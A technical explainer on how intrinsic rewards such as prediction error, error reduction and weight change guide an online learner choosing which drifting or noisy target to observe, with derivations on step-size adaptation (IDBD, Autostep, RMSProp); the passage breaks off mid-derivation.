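# How Surprise, Error Reduction and Weight Change Steer an Online Learner's Choice of Actions

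## The task: choosing which changing quantity to observe next

In machine learning, an online learner updates its estimates after every observation and does not store the data for later training. Some online learners must keep many predictions accurate while observing only one of the predicted quantities at a time, so they need a rule for choosing what to observe next. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take, can produce such a rule. The designer computes a reward from the system's own learning, for instance from the size of its latest error, and has a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise it. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, to distinguish it from an extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment, like the points in a game.

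For example, a stationary robot might have four sensors, read one of them per second, and keep an estimate of the current value of each. A distance sensor points at a wall and returns the same number every time, so one reading is enough. Two light sensors return readings that scatter around a fixed average, so each needs many readings, but once the average is known, further readings add almost nothing. A thermometer measures the temperature of the motor, which keeps drifting up and down, so the robot needs to read it for as long as it runs to keep the estimate up to date. An engineer who knew all this could write the schedule by hand, but the robot's software starts without that knowledge and has only the readings to learn from.

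Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, formalized this problem and used it to compare 14 intrinsic rewards. They were more broadly interested in reinforcement learning systems that learn many predictions from one stream of experience, but they deliberately chose a much simpler setting. In a full system, the learning algorithms can diverge, every component needs tuning, and the system must first reach situations where there is something to learn. Any of these problems could hide the effect of the reward.

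### The formal problem

There are N targets, a target being a quantity that a predictor tries to estimate. At each time step the behaviour learner, the part of the system that turns intrinsic rewards into a choice of action, picks one of N actions. Action i reveals one sample of target i and nothing about the others. The sample c comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The mean itself takes a random step each time:

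μ ← μ + ε, where ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ξ²,

and a clipping rule keeps μ between −50 and 50. So σ² sets how noisy a single look is, and ξ² sets how fast the truth moves. Each mean follows this rule at every time step, whichever action the behaviour learner takes. Observing a target does not hold it still.

Every target has its own predictor, which here consists of a single number w, the current estimate of the mean. When a sample arrives, the predictor computes the prediction error δ = c − w and moves its estimate part of the way towards the sample:

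w ← w + αδ

This is the delta rule, and the fraction α is the step size. If the estimate is 10, the sample 14 and the step size 0.25, the new estimate is 11. The other N − 1 estimates do not change. A step size of 1 replaces the estimate with the latest sample, while a small one averages over many samples. Neither suits every target, so some predictors adapt their step size.

Linke and colleagues added two restrictions to imitate large systems, such as robots with many sensors, which observe only part of what drives their data. The predictors may not keep a history of past samples, and the learner gets no signal when a target's noise or drift changes.

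The aim is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

MSE(t) = (1/t) Σₖ (1/N) Σᵢ (wₖ,ᵢ − μₖ,ᵢ)²

Here k runs over the time steps up to t and i over the N targets. The measure is the mean squared error of all predictions over the whole run. It compares each estimate with the true mean, not with a noisy sample, and counts every target at every step, including those the learner has not observed for a long time. Because early errors stay in the average, a system that learns quickly scores better than one that reaches the same accuracy late. The task uses no external reward.

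### Why the learner cannot measure its own objective

The system has no access to MSE(t), for two separate reasons. It observes one target per step, so it has no current information about the other N − 1 errors. Even for the target it does observe, the sample is a noisy stand-in for the mean. Write the sample as c = μ + e, where e is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Then δ = (μ − w) + e, and squaring and averaging over the noise gives

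E[δ²] = (μ − w)² + σ²

The cross term vanishes because e averages to zero whatever w is. The objective contains only the first part. The second part is irreducible error, which is noise that learning cannot remove. A squared prediction error of 1 might come from a perfect estimate of a noisy target, or from an estimate that is off by 1 on a target with no noise. Telling these cases apart takes a series of samples, because noise pushes the error up and down at random, while a lagging estimate tends to miss on the same side several times in a row.

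Theorists study such problems as partial monitoring, where the feedback reveals only part of the true loss. Linke and colleagues found no method they could use in that literature. To their knowledge, its algorithms assumed a finite set of outcomes, and nobody had yet dealt with targets that change over time. They instead used a reward that the system can compute. The behaviour learner picks an action, the chosen target yields a sample, and the predictor updates. A formula then turns statistics of that predictor into a reward, and the behaviour learner adjusts its preference for the action it took. The reward is a proxy for the improvement in MSE, and a bad proxy leads the system to the wrong targets however well the behaviour learner maximises it.

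The proxy also changes while the behaviour learner is learning from it. As a predictor improves, the reward for observing its target usually falls. While the system observes something else, the target may drift, and the reward for returning to it may rise. The learner's actions therefore affect the rewards those actions bring later, even though they don't affect the targets.

### Constant, distractor, drifter

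The simplest test problem in the 2020 study has four targets: one constant, two distractors and one drifter. In the robot example, the wall is the constant, the light sensors are the distractors and the thermometer is the drifter.

| Target | Starting mean | Noise variance σ² | Drift variance ξ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | drawn at random from −50 to 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Distractor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drifter | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

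The distractor is based on the "noisy TV", a standard example in this literature. A system that seeks out whatever it predicts badly will keep watching a screen of static, because static never becomes predictable. The drifter has no sampling noise, so each observation returns its exact current value, and all of the learner's error on it comes from the estimate lagging behind that value.

In one step the drifter typically moves by about 0.3 (the square root of 0.1), while a distractor sample typically misses its own mean by 1. Over a short stretch the distractors therefore produce the bigger errors. The drifter needs ten steps without observation before its expected squared error reaches 1, which is a distractor's expected squared error at every observation, even when the estimate of its mean is perfect. Over a long run the order reverses. Without the clipping, 50,000 steps of drift would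 give the drifter's mean a standard deviation of about 70, so in practice it roams over the whole range from −50 to 50, while the distractors stay around zero. A reward that depends on recent errors can therefore rank the targets differently according to how far back it looks.

The experiments add two harder problems, one that reassigns the target types partway through and one with eight actions and a target that jumps.

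### What good behaviour looks like

Linke and colleagues stated in advance how a well-directed system should act on the four targets. It should try every action at the start, then soon stop observing the constant, whose error falls to zero. It should observe the distractors for longer, because noise makes their means slower to learn, and stop when its estimates have settled at the correct value of zero. It should then spend most of its time on the drifter, where the error can never stay at zero.

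The learner should divide its observations very unevenly. The constant needs few of them. With a step size of 0.25, a starting error of 50 falls below 0.01 after 30 updates, and with a step size of 1 a single update removes it. If the predictor takes the plain average of n samples from a distractor, its expected squared error is 1/n, and one more sample lowers it by roughly 1/n². This small gain lasts for the rest of the run because the mean does not move. For the drifter, with a step size of 1 and an observation at every step, the expected squared error stays at 0.1. Skipping one observation adds another 0.1 for a single step, and the next observation removes the addition. With T steps remaining, an extra distractor sample is therefore worth a skipped observation of the drifter only while T/n² exceeds 0.1. If T is 50,000, the length of the study's first experiment, the break-even point is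 about n = 700.

Sampling two distractors 700 times each takes 1,400 steps, less than 3% of the run. The system does best to spread these steps out so that the drifter never goes unobserved for long. Choosing at random among the four actions would observe the drifter once every four steps on average and leave its expected squared error at 0.4, four times the attainable level. This benchmark is slightly optimistic because the calculation uses the true noise and drift variances, which the learner does not have.

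Systems commonly fall short either by returning repeatedly to the distractors or by observing all four targets nearly equally often. Linke and colleagues point out that equal choice gives a lower overall error than fixation on the distractors, so a mediocre error may mean that the reward produced no preference among the targets. They therefore recorded which actions each reward led to, as well as the error.

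The learner also cannot safely drop a target for good, because a target that has been constant for a long time can start to move, and only an occasional look would reveal it.

### Three families of reward

The rewards in the comparison differ mainly in which trace of learning they measure.

- **Surprise rewards** grow with the prediction error, so they favour the targets that the system currently predicts worst.
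- **Error-reduction rewards**, which many papers call learning progress, grow with a fall in prediction error, so they favour targets on which the predictions have been getting better.
- **Rewards for the amount of learning** grow with the size of the change that an observation makes to the predictor, whether or not the predictions improve; weight change (how far the estimate moved) and Bayesian surprise (how far a whole distribution of beliefs moved) both belong here.

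On a distractor whose mean the system has already learned, the error stays large, its long-run trend is flat, and the size of the weight change depends on the step size. This mostly explains why the families behave differently.

### Where the idea came from

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the surprise reward in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991). It rewards a controller whenever its world model, which predicts the next input from the current input and action, makes a wrong prediction. As the model improves in some situation, the reward there shrinks and the controller moves on, which is the "boredom" of the title. The scheme fails in a partly random environment because the prediction errors never disappear.

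Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described this flaw and rewarded improvement in the model's reliability instead of error. He tested this in a simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, but this comparison doesn't show how the reward performs against other intrinsic rewards. The same paper suggests, in a single sentence, predicting future changes in the model's weight vector instead, which is close to the weight-change reward that Linke and colleagues tested almost thirty years later.

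Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, applied learning progress to physical robots. They warned that a robot rewarded for error might settle on running fast into a wall, because it cannot predict the bounce. They also pointed out that if a robot measures progress by comparing its error now with its error a moment ago, switching from a hard activity to an easy one counts as progress, although the robot has learned nothing. To fix this, they divided the robot's experience into regions and kept a separate record of errors for each. The four-target task already separates errors this way, since each target has its own predictor and statistics. On a baby's play mat, their robot began with situations that were easy to learn and moved on to harder ones, and it avoided situations where there was nothing to learn.

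Researchers have not settled the choice of reward. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, treat both of Schmidhuber's rewards as approximations to one quantity, the current error minus the error that would remain after training had converged. Rewarding raw error amounts to setting the remaining error to zero, and rewarding one-step improvement amounts to estimating it from a single noisy sample. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, are more critical. They describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At start-up a system must choose, permanently, between a mode that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a mode that displays random digits and colours. Both of the prediction-error rewards they analyse reach their maximum only when the system chooses the display, which is effectively a distractor because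 it follows a known random rule and offers nothing to learn. The case is extreme because the choice is permanent, whereas in the four-target task a system can always go back and look again.

The same kind of choice now arises in training language models. *PAC* (2026) describes a controller that decides how many examples to draw from each of several training tasks. It scores a task by the estimated size of the update that the task causes, scaled up by recent gains in reward, so the score combines amount of learning with learning progress. A task that is useful now may have little left to teach after a few updates, and a stalled task may become learnable. The drifter and the distractor represent this difficulty in a simpler form.

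### Intrinsic reward as the whole objective or as a bonus

Most work on intrinsic rewards instead combines them with an external reward. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, splits the total reward into an external and an internal part, which a designer can add together, and treats the case with no external reward separately. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest a weighted sum. In the recent research that Linke and colleagues surveyed, the intrinsic part is usually a bonus that makes the system explore more while it pursues a single external task, such as winning a game.

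In that setting, the bonus is judged by the external score. A crude bonus can score well if it leads the system to the first external reward, which then guides part of its behaviour. The four-target task has no external reward, so the intrinsic reward determines every preference the behaviour learner forms. The system is judged on the accuracy of all its predictions, so a tendency to seek out noise directly increases the measured error.

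The two settings also suit different rewards. A popular bonus rewards visits to places the system has rarely seen, which is a sensible way to search a large maze for a hidden prize. Linke and colleagues left such count-based rewards out of their comparison because, in a task with no places to discover, they lead the system to observe every target equally often, whether it is the wall or the thermometer.

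## Letting each predictor set its own step size

A designer has to decide how the predictors learn before choosing an intrinsic reward. The reward can only direct samples to a predictor, and the predictor's step size determines how much each sample improves its predictions. With a fixed step size of 0.25, a predictor of a distractor ends up as accurate as a plain average of seven samples, and a thousand more samples do not improve it, whatever the reward. The earlier estimate that a distractor should get about 700 samples assumed a predictor that averages all its samples.

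The rewards also depend on the step size, because it affects the error, the fall in error and the change in the estimate. The weight-change reward contains it as a factor. Linke and colleagues therefore have the behaviour learner divide up the observations and leave each predictor to learn properly from those it receives. A reward could instead compensate for a bad predictor by shrinking when that predictor is fitting noise. They object that if a statistic were good enough to detect this, the predictor could use it to correct its own learning. That seems right for the step size, though a reward can still favour the wrong target when every predictor works well.

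### The steady error of a fixed step size

Suppose a predictor with step size α observes its target at every time step. Let d = w − μ be the gap between the estimate and the true mean just before an observation. With e for the sampling noise and ε for the drift, as before, the delta rule changes the gap to (1 − α)d + αe and the mean then moves by ε, so the next gap is

d′ = (1 − α)d + αe − ε

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Once the effect of the starting error has died away, the gap has the same variance P at every step:

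P = (1 − α)²P + α²σ² + ξ²

Solving for P gives the steady error variance:

P = (α²σ² + ξ²) / (α(2 − α))

For α = 0.25 the denominator is 0.4375. The distractor (σ² = 1, no drift) has P = 0.0625/0.4375 = 0.143, the one-seventh mentioned above. The drifter (ξ² = 0.1, no noise) has P = 0.1/0.4375 = 0.229. Other step sizes give the following values.

| Step size α | Distractor P | Drifter P |
|---|---|---|
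| 1/128 | 0.004 | 6.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.526 |
| 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.229 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

When distractors and a drifter share a step size, changing it to reduce the error on one kind of target increases the error on the other. For two distractors and one drifter, the best shared step size would be 0.2 if the system could observe all three at every step, giving a total error of 0.5. Separate step sizes, shrinking towards 0 for the distractors and staying at 1 for the drifter, would bring the total close to 0.1. Linke and colleagues gave all their fixed-step predictors a shared value between 1/128 and 1/4, which forced this compromise.

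Shrinking every step size over time does not help either. With α = 1/n after n samples, the predictor computes a plain average, which is ideal for a distractor, but by the thousandth sample it can no longer follow a moving mean.

Someone who knew both variances could set each step size by hand. Writing q for ξ²/σ², the value that minimises P is

α* = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for a noise variance of 1. Besides depending on unknown variances, the formula needs an adjustment specific to the four-target task. If the system observes a target only once every m steps, the drift variance between observations adds up to mξ², which replaces ξ² in the formula. One drifter in the study's eight-action problem has noise and drift variances of 0.01 each. Its best step size is 0.62 if the system observes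 it at every step and 0.83 if it observes it every fourth step. The best step size therefore depends on the behaviour learner's choices, which the designer cannot know beforehand.

### From IDBD to Autostep

The signs of a predictor's consecutive errors indicate whether its step size α is too large or too small. When a noisy sample pulls the estimate of a distractor too high, the next sample will probably fall below it, so consecutive errors tend to have opposite signs, with a correlation of −α/2. When an estimate lags behind its target, consecutive errors tend to share a sign, and on a noise-free drifter their correlation is 1 − α. At α = 0.25, these correlations are −0.125 and +0.75. At the best step size α*, consecutive errors are uncorrelated.

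Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, turned this into an algorithm called IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta). It applies gradient descent to the step size itself. Write α = e^β, which keeps α positive, and let h be the amount by which the current estimate would differ if β had been slightly larger all along. Differentiating the update w + αδ with respect to β gives a rule for h:

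h ← (1 − α)h + αδ

The gradient of ½δ² with respect to β is −δh, so gradient descent gives the update β ← β + θδh, where θ, the meta step size, sets how fast the step size changes. Since h is a weighted sum of past errors, the step size rises when the latest error has the same sign as the recent ones and falls when it has the opposite sign. Sutton showed that on drifting tasks IDBD beats the ordinary delta rule and finds the optimal step sizes.

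Its weakness is that the best θ depends on the target's units. The product δh has the target's units squared, so a θ tuned for a sensor that reports in volts is wrong for the same sensor in millivolts. When Degris and colleagues varied the weights to be learned from ±0.1 to ±10, the best θ changed by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for the ordinary delta rule did not change.

Mahmood (2010) developed Autostep in *Automatic Step-Size Adaptation in Incremental Supervised Learning* to remove this tuning. He designed it on three simulated problems and six that involved predicting a robot's sensor readings, then tested it on six more robot problems. A meta step size of 0.01 performed close to the best on all fifteen problems.

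### Autostep line by line

Linke and colleagues specialised Autostep to predictors that consist of a single number. After each observation the predictor carries out three updates, starting from n = 1, h = 0 and α = 1:

n ← max(|δh|, n + α(|δh| − n)/10000)

α ← min(α · exp(κδh/n), 0.5)

h ← (1 − α)h + αδ

**The normaliser n** tracks how large |δh| tends to get. It rises immediately when |δh| exceeds it and falls very slowly, so δh/n has no units and always lies between −1 and 1.

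Each observation multiplies the step size α by a factor between e^−κ and e^κ, where κ is the meta step size. The study tested κ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as 0, which switches the adaptation off. At κ = 0.1, one observation can change the step size by about 10% at most. Suppose α = 0.5, h = 0.4, n = 1 and κ = 0.1. An error of −0.6 gives δh = −0.24 and lowers α to 0.488. An error of +0.6 would raise α to 0.512, but the cap keeps it at 0.5.

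**The error trace h** follows the same rule as in IDBD.

The cap of 0.5 is lower than in Mahmood's original method, which scaled the step size down only when an update would overshoot the sample. For a single-number predictor, that means a limit of 1. The lower cap raises the steady error on the noise-free drifter to 0.133, when 0.1 is possible. The starting value of 1 hardly matters, because the trace is zero at the first observation, so the exponential equals 1 and the cap immediately cuts α to 0.5.

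The same three lines treat the target types differently:

- **Constant.** At α = 0.5 each observation halves the error. The errors all have the same sign and push α against the cap. Once the error is zero, δh is zero and α stays where it is, so the predictor can respond quickly if the constant ever starts to move.
- **Distractor.** Errors tend to alternate in sign, so α falls. The fall slows down as it proceeds, because the correlation −α/2 weakens with α. Getting from 0.5 to 0.01 takes at least 39 observations when κ = 0.1 and at least 391 when κ = 0.01, and usually many more.
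- **Drifter.** The errors keep the same sign for several observations in a row, so α stays at the cap.

Linke and colleagues plotted a sample run with this pattern. The step sizes of the two distractors fell together, while those of the constant and the drifter stayed high and their lines overlapped, as they would if both were at the cap.

After a noisy target jumps, the slow normaliser can keep the step size large when the predictor ought to be averaging again. If α is 0.5 and the mean jumps by 30, the next two errors are about 30 and 15, the trace reaches 15, and δh reaches 225. The normaliser rises to that value and needs about 14,000 further observations of the target to halve. Meanwhile, ordinary noise with products around 1 changes the step size by less than 0.05% at a time, even at κ = 0.1. Mahmood chose a slow normaliser because rare large errors had otherwise made the adaptation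 unstable.

### How self-adjusting a predictor can be

A self-adjusting predictor raises its own step size when it can make progress and lowers it when it cannot. Linke and colleagues call such a predictor "introspective" and treat introspection as a matter of degree. Their scale runs from a learner that updates at random to an exact Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over the target's mean and updates it by the rules of probability.

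For Gaussian targets with known variances, the Bayesian learner also follows the delta rule, with the step size

α = P / (P + σ²)

where P is its current uncertainty about the mean. On a distractor about which it knows nothing at first, its step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is the plain average. On a noise-free drifter the step size is always 1, and on a target with both noise and drift it settles at α*. Autostep approximates these values from the signs of errors, without knowing the variances, but more slowly and never above 0.5.

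A fixed-step predictor may match the Bayesian learner on one target if the designer picks the right α, but no single α matches it on both a distractor and a drifter. Bayesian learning is hard to achieve in practice because the learner needs a correct model of how its target behaves. Linke and colleagues note that the learner could keep beliefs about the drift rate as well as the mean, but doubt that it would have the true model.

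### Whether RMSProp and Adam would also serve

RMSProp and Adam, two standard optimisers for neural networks, also adapt a separate step size for each parameter. Linke and colleagues report that RMSProp and a related method, AdaDelta, gave results qualitatively similar to Autostep's. They add that self-adjusting learners are the most common kind in deep reinforcement learning. If so, a designer could use the optimiser already in place.

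There is good reason for doubt. RMSProp keeps a running average g of the squared gradient, which for a single-number predictor is δ², and sets

α = η / √g

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here η is a fixed number that the designer chooses. Large errors therefore always lead to a small step size, whether they come from noise, which calls for a smaller step, or from drift, which calls for a larger one.

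Degris and colleagues tested this on a single drifting target with noise variance 1. They ran the experiment for a million steps, drawing a new standard deviation for the drift between 0 and 3 every 50,000 steps. RMSProp lowered its step size when it should have raised it and vice versa, while IDBD tracked the optimum. By the formulas above, the best step size rises from 0.10 to 0.91 as the drift's standard deviation goes from 0.1 to 3. Even with ideal tracking, the typical error grows from about 1.05 to 3.3, so RMSProp would cut its step size by a factor of three.

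Their other test is weaker evidence for the four-target task. It has one predictor with 20 inputs and 20 weights. Fifteen of the true weights are always zero, and the other five are +1 or −1, with one of the five flipping sign every 20 steps. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than the plain delta rule with one tuned step size, and IDBD did as well as a version given the best step sizes. But Adam and RMSProp did worse here largely because all 20 weights share one prediction error, which makes their step sizes nearly identical, whereas in the four-target task each predictor has its own error.

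The claim of similar results is more plausible for the four targets, at least while the system observes the drifter often. With η = 0.25 and the running average replaced by its long-run mean, RMSProp settles at a step size of about 0.23 on a distractor. On a drifter that the system observes at every step, the errors are small and the step size is about 0.77, so the drifter correctly gets the larger step size. If the system observes the drifter only once every ten steps, the drift between observations makes the errors larger and the step size falls to about 0.12. The ranking reverses at roughly one observation every five steps. RMSProp would thus help a system that already observes the drifter often but hinder one that rarely does. The distractor's step size also never shrinks towards zero, so its estimate keeps moving with the noise, and by the definition above RMSProp is at best weakly self-adjusting.

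*Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction* (Jacobsen, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, is also hard to reconcile with the claim. It tested step-size methods on one target whose noise and drift both changed periodically. AdaDelta and another common method, AdaGrad, failed completely, while the new method, AdaGain, matched the optimal step size. IDBD could reach a lower error than AdaGain, but only with a tiny fraction of its settings.

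Work from 2026 is consistent with this. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam with plain gradient descent, of which the delta rule is the simplest case, on four problems whose solutions drift. Plain gradient descent tracked the solution better when drift dominated, and Adam did better when noise dominated. Besides adapting step sizes, Adam averages past gradients, which are out of date under drift. *Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) derives an error bound for Adam on drifting parameters. The bound reduces to the delta rule's trade-off, with a noise term that grows with α and a drift term that grows with 1/α, but only when Adam's settings switch off both the averaging and the adaptation.

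In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) returned to the task with the flipping weights. Over 200,000 steps without noise, the mean squared error was 3.628 for the plain delta rule and 1.486 for IDBD. Their method, FADE, adapts how fast each weight decays towards zero, and combined with IDBD it reached 1.246. With noise of variance 1, the three errors were 5.119, 2.937 and 2.646. They also trained a neural network to imitate another network, some of whose output weights kept changing sign. Over the last 500,000 steps, Adam had an error of 0.0170, no better than plain gradient descent at 0.0168, and AdamW, which adds a fixed decay, had 0.0138. Plain gradient descent with FADE reached 0.0073. Decay suits these tasks because the useless weights should be zero, but if a drifter's mean had moved to 40, decay would keep pulling the estimate away from the truth.

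A designer who already uses RMSProp can add a method that adjusts the step size according to its effect on learning. Jacobsen and colleagues added AdaGain to RMSProp to predict 53 sensors of a mobile robot. The combination reached accurate predictions sooner than AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, and tracked the sensors about equally well afterwards.

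## Rewards for prediction error and for its reduction

Each observation produces one prediction error, δ. The simplest intrinsic rewards are the absolute error |δ| and the squared error δ², both of which reward surprise.

Rewards based on absolute and squared error differ mostly in scale. If the initial estimate of the constant is off by 50, the first observation gives a reward of 50 under absolute error and 2,500 under squared error. With a step size of 0.25, the reward from the constant is below 1 under either formula after 14 updates, and soon almost nothing. For the rest of the run, the system chooses between the distractors and the drifter.

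### The noisy TV in numbers

A predictor with α = 0.25 that observes its target at every step has an average squared error of E[δ²] = P + σ², where P is the steady error variance from the earlier formula. A reward equal to the squared error therefore averages 0.143 + 1 = 1.14 for the distractor and P = 0.23 for the drifter, which has no sampling noise. The errors are Gaussian with mean zero, so the average of |δ| is √(2/π), about 0.8, times their standard deviation. A reward equal to the absolute error thus averages 0.85 for the distractor and 0.38 for the drifter.

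The system gets five times as much reward from the distractor, which it has already learned, as from the target that still needs attention. This is the noisy TV problem. Seven-eighths of the distractor's squared-error reward is σ², its irreducible error. The remaining eighth also persists, because a fixed step size keeps the estimate moving with the noise.

The reward for observing the drifter rises when the system observes it less often, because drift builds up between visits. If the system observes it in a fraction f of the steps, the average squared error at a visit is 0.229/f, which equals the distractor's 1.14 when f is one-fifth. A behaviour learner that moves towards the action with the higher reward should therefore settle near one observation of the drifter in five and spend the rest on the distractors. Maximising this reward then gives a mean squared error of about 0.36 over all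 four targets, which is worse than the 0.30 from choosing at random.

Better predictors make the problem worse. Suppose each predictor adjusts its own step size, and the distractor's has fallen to nearly 0 while the drifter's stays at Autostep's cap of 0.5. The distractor still gives a reward of 1.00, but the drifter now gives only 0.13, and the system returns to the drifter about once every seven or eight steps.

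Surprise rewards work well enough when every target is equally noisy, because σ² then adds the same amount to every reward and the ranking depends only on P. If the designer knew each target's noise variance, subtracting it from δ² would also correct the ranking, but the learner would normally have to estimate it.

Linke and colleagues tested two similar rewards, which performed poorly enough that they left them out of the results. One is the variance of the error, Var[δ]. In the steady state the mean error is zero, so the variance equals the average squared error and fails for the same reason. The other is the positive part of the error, max(δ, 0). Ady (2017) explains that this can make sense when the system predicts value, because it then favours areas that seem better than expected. But a temperature reading above its prediction is no better than one below it. On the steady targets this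 reward gives half as much as absolute error, and it is always zero for a constant target that lies below its initial estimate.

### Smoothing the error before taking its size

Averaging the errors with their signs should cancel much of a distractor's noise and keep much of a drifter's lag, because a lagging estimate tends to miss on the same side. The reward called expected error does this. After each observation of a target, the learner updates a running average

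δ̄ ← (1 − β)δ̄ + βδ

and pays |δ̄|. The smoothing rate β sets how quickly the average forgets. The order of the operations matters here, because averaging |δ| instead of δ would give 0.85 and 0.38 again.

With α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, expected error pays about 0.11 for the distractor and 0.20 for the drifter, which is the right order. In general, the variance of the drifter's running average, divided by the distractor's, is

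ξ²(1 + (1 − α)(1 − β)) / (2αβσ²)

when the system observes both at every step and both use the same α. Here ξ² is the drifter's drift variance and σ² the distractor's noise variance. At α = 0.25 the ratio exceeds 1 for any β below about 0.3.

This depends on how the predictors learn. With a step size of 0.01 for the distractor and 0.5 for the drifter, roughly what Autostep produces, the same smoothing gives a reward of 0.18 for the distractor and 0.11 for the drifter. The distractor's errors no longer tend to alternate in sign, so they cancel less completely, and the drifter's estimate catches up before many errors of one sign accumulate.

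The running average also lags behind the actual error. Linke and colleagues used a version that gives the first error full weight, so if the first prediction of a constant target is off by 50, the smoothed error starts at 50. At α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, the actual error falls below 0.2 after 20 updates, but the smoothed error takes nearly 50 updates. Slower smoothing lengthens this delay. The learner updates these statistics only when it observes the target, so the average for a drifting target stays the same while the learner ignores it, even as the target moves away from the prediction.

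### Unexpected demon error

White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, divides the smoothed error by its usual size:

UDE = |δ̄| / (√Var[δ] + ε)

The name stands for "unexpected demon error". A demon is one of many predictors that learn in parallel from a robot's stream of sensor data, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator depends on recent errors, while the variance in the denominator is an average over the whole run. The reward is large when recent errors are biased in one direction by more than would be expected from this predictor's past errors.

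Dividing by the standard deviation removes the target's units, so a designer can compare a light sensor with a current sensor. Ady's research poster gives the denominator as the variance, but dividing by the variance would leave units in the reward, and changing the target from metres to millimetres would make the reward a thousand times smaller.

The division alone does not solve the noisy TV problem. Without smoothing, |δ| divided by its standard deviation averages 0.8 for every target with Gaussian errors, whether the errors come from noise or drift. Smoothing separates noise from drift, and the division then helps the drifting target, whose errors are small overall. The table below gives the average rewards when the system observes the target at every step and the early errors have died away.

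| Reward | Distractor, α = 0.25 | Drifter, α = 0.25 | Distractor, α = 0.01 | Drifter, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.14 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Absolute error | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Expected error, β = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Unexpected demon error, β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Unexpected demon error is the only one of the four that ranks the drifter first in both cases.

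White designed the measure to detect sudden change, so that the robot could react before ordinary learning had absorbed it. An isolated outlier should matter much less than a lasting shift. Suppose the errors normally have a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1. A single error of 5 moves the running average by 0.5, while ten in a row bring it to about 3.3. After a lasting shift, the measure can fall because the predictor learns the new situation and its errors shrink, or because the errors stay large for so long that the standard deviation rises too. In the second case, the system stops reacting to the errors although the predictions are still bad. This is appropriate if the target has become noise, but not if the predictor is merely slow to learn it.

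White tried unexpected demon error on logged robot data. The measure was low for one predictor that had learned for over an hour to forecast a light sensor's reading. The robot then stalled in front of a lamp, and the light saturated the sensor. The measure rose sharply and began to fall only as the forecast adjusted.

He also used the measure to choose the robot's movements, in an experiment that first appeared in a 2014 workshop paper with Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton. The robot, a small wheeled iRobot Create, chose an action every 30 milliseconds. It learned to predict how many steps it could drive forward before bumping into something, and how much battery current it would draw if it kept rotating on the spot. A hand-written rule chose between the matching movements, driving and rotating, according to the unexpected demon error of each prediction, or at random when the value it checked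 was below 0.2. The robot then kept to the chosen movement for 120 steps, about 3.6 seconds, unless it hit something.

Once both predictions had levelled off, White put a five-pound weight on the robot's back. The prediction of battery current became wrong, its unexpected demon error rose, and the robot kept rotating until the prediction was accurate again. The measure evidently detected a real change and led the robot to the movement that would correct the prediction. But this is weak evidence for unexpected demon error as a reward. The experiment had one disturbance and only two predictions, neither of them a deliberate distractor. The rule had a fixed threshold, and no reinforcement learning algorithm was used to maximise a reward.

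### One sample, scored before and after the update

Rewarding a fall in error seems like a natural solution to the noisy TV problem. Researchers use "error reduction" and "learning progress" for several different calculations. Chartouny and Girard list a decrease in prediction errors, an absolute difference in the percentage of correct answers or in competence, and a change in the precision of an internal model. Even when the learner estimates a single number with the delta rule, three versions are common, and they reward different things.

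One version scores the same sample twice. Before the update, the sample c misses the estimate by |δ|. The update moves the estimate by αδ towards the sample and leaves a miss of (1 − α)|δ|. The reduction is

|δ| − (1 − α)|δ| = α|δ|

which is positive whenever δ is not zero. It is also exactly the distance that the estimate moved, so here error reduction and weight change are the same reward. With a fixed step size it never vanishes on noise. At α = 0.25 it pays 0.21 for the distractor and 0.10 for the drifter.

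Squared errors show how much of this payment is spurious. The reduction is then δ² − (1 − α)²δ², or α(2 − α)δ². Substituting the steady error variance gives an average payment of

ξ² + 2ασ²

The update's true effect is the average fall in (w − μ)², the squared distance between the estimate and the real mean. In the steady state this is exactly ξ², because each update removes, on average, the error that one step of drift adds. The reward therefore exceeds the true effect by 2ασ². The distractor gets 0.5 although its estimate does not improve, while the drifter gets the correct value, 0.1.

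The distractor's reward is too high because the error reduction is measured on the same sample used for the update. The excess shrinks with the step size, and once the distractor's α falls below 0.05, the drifter gives more reward. A predictor that adjusts its own step size can therefore make this kind of error reduction work as a reward, but it doesn't help when the reward is squared error.

Linke and colleagues liken their error reduction to "prediction gain", a 2017 measure for choosing which task a neural network should train on next. But prediction gain compares the loss on one batch of data before and after training on it, whereas the error reduction in their experiments compares errors on two different samples.

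### The error on one sample minus the error on the next

In the published table of the 2020 study, error reduction is

|δₖ₋₁| − |δₖ|

where k counts the observations of one target. There are bars around each error but none around the difference, so the reward is negative when the error grows.

Adding up the payments over K further observations of a target cancels everything in between:

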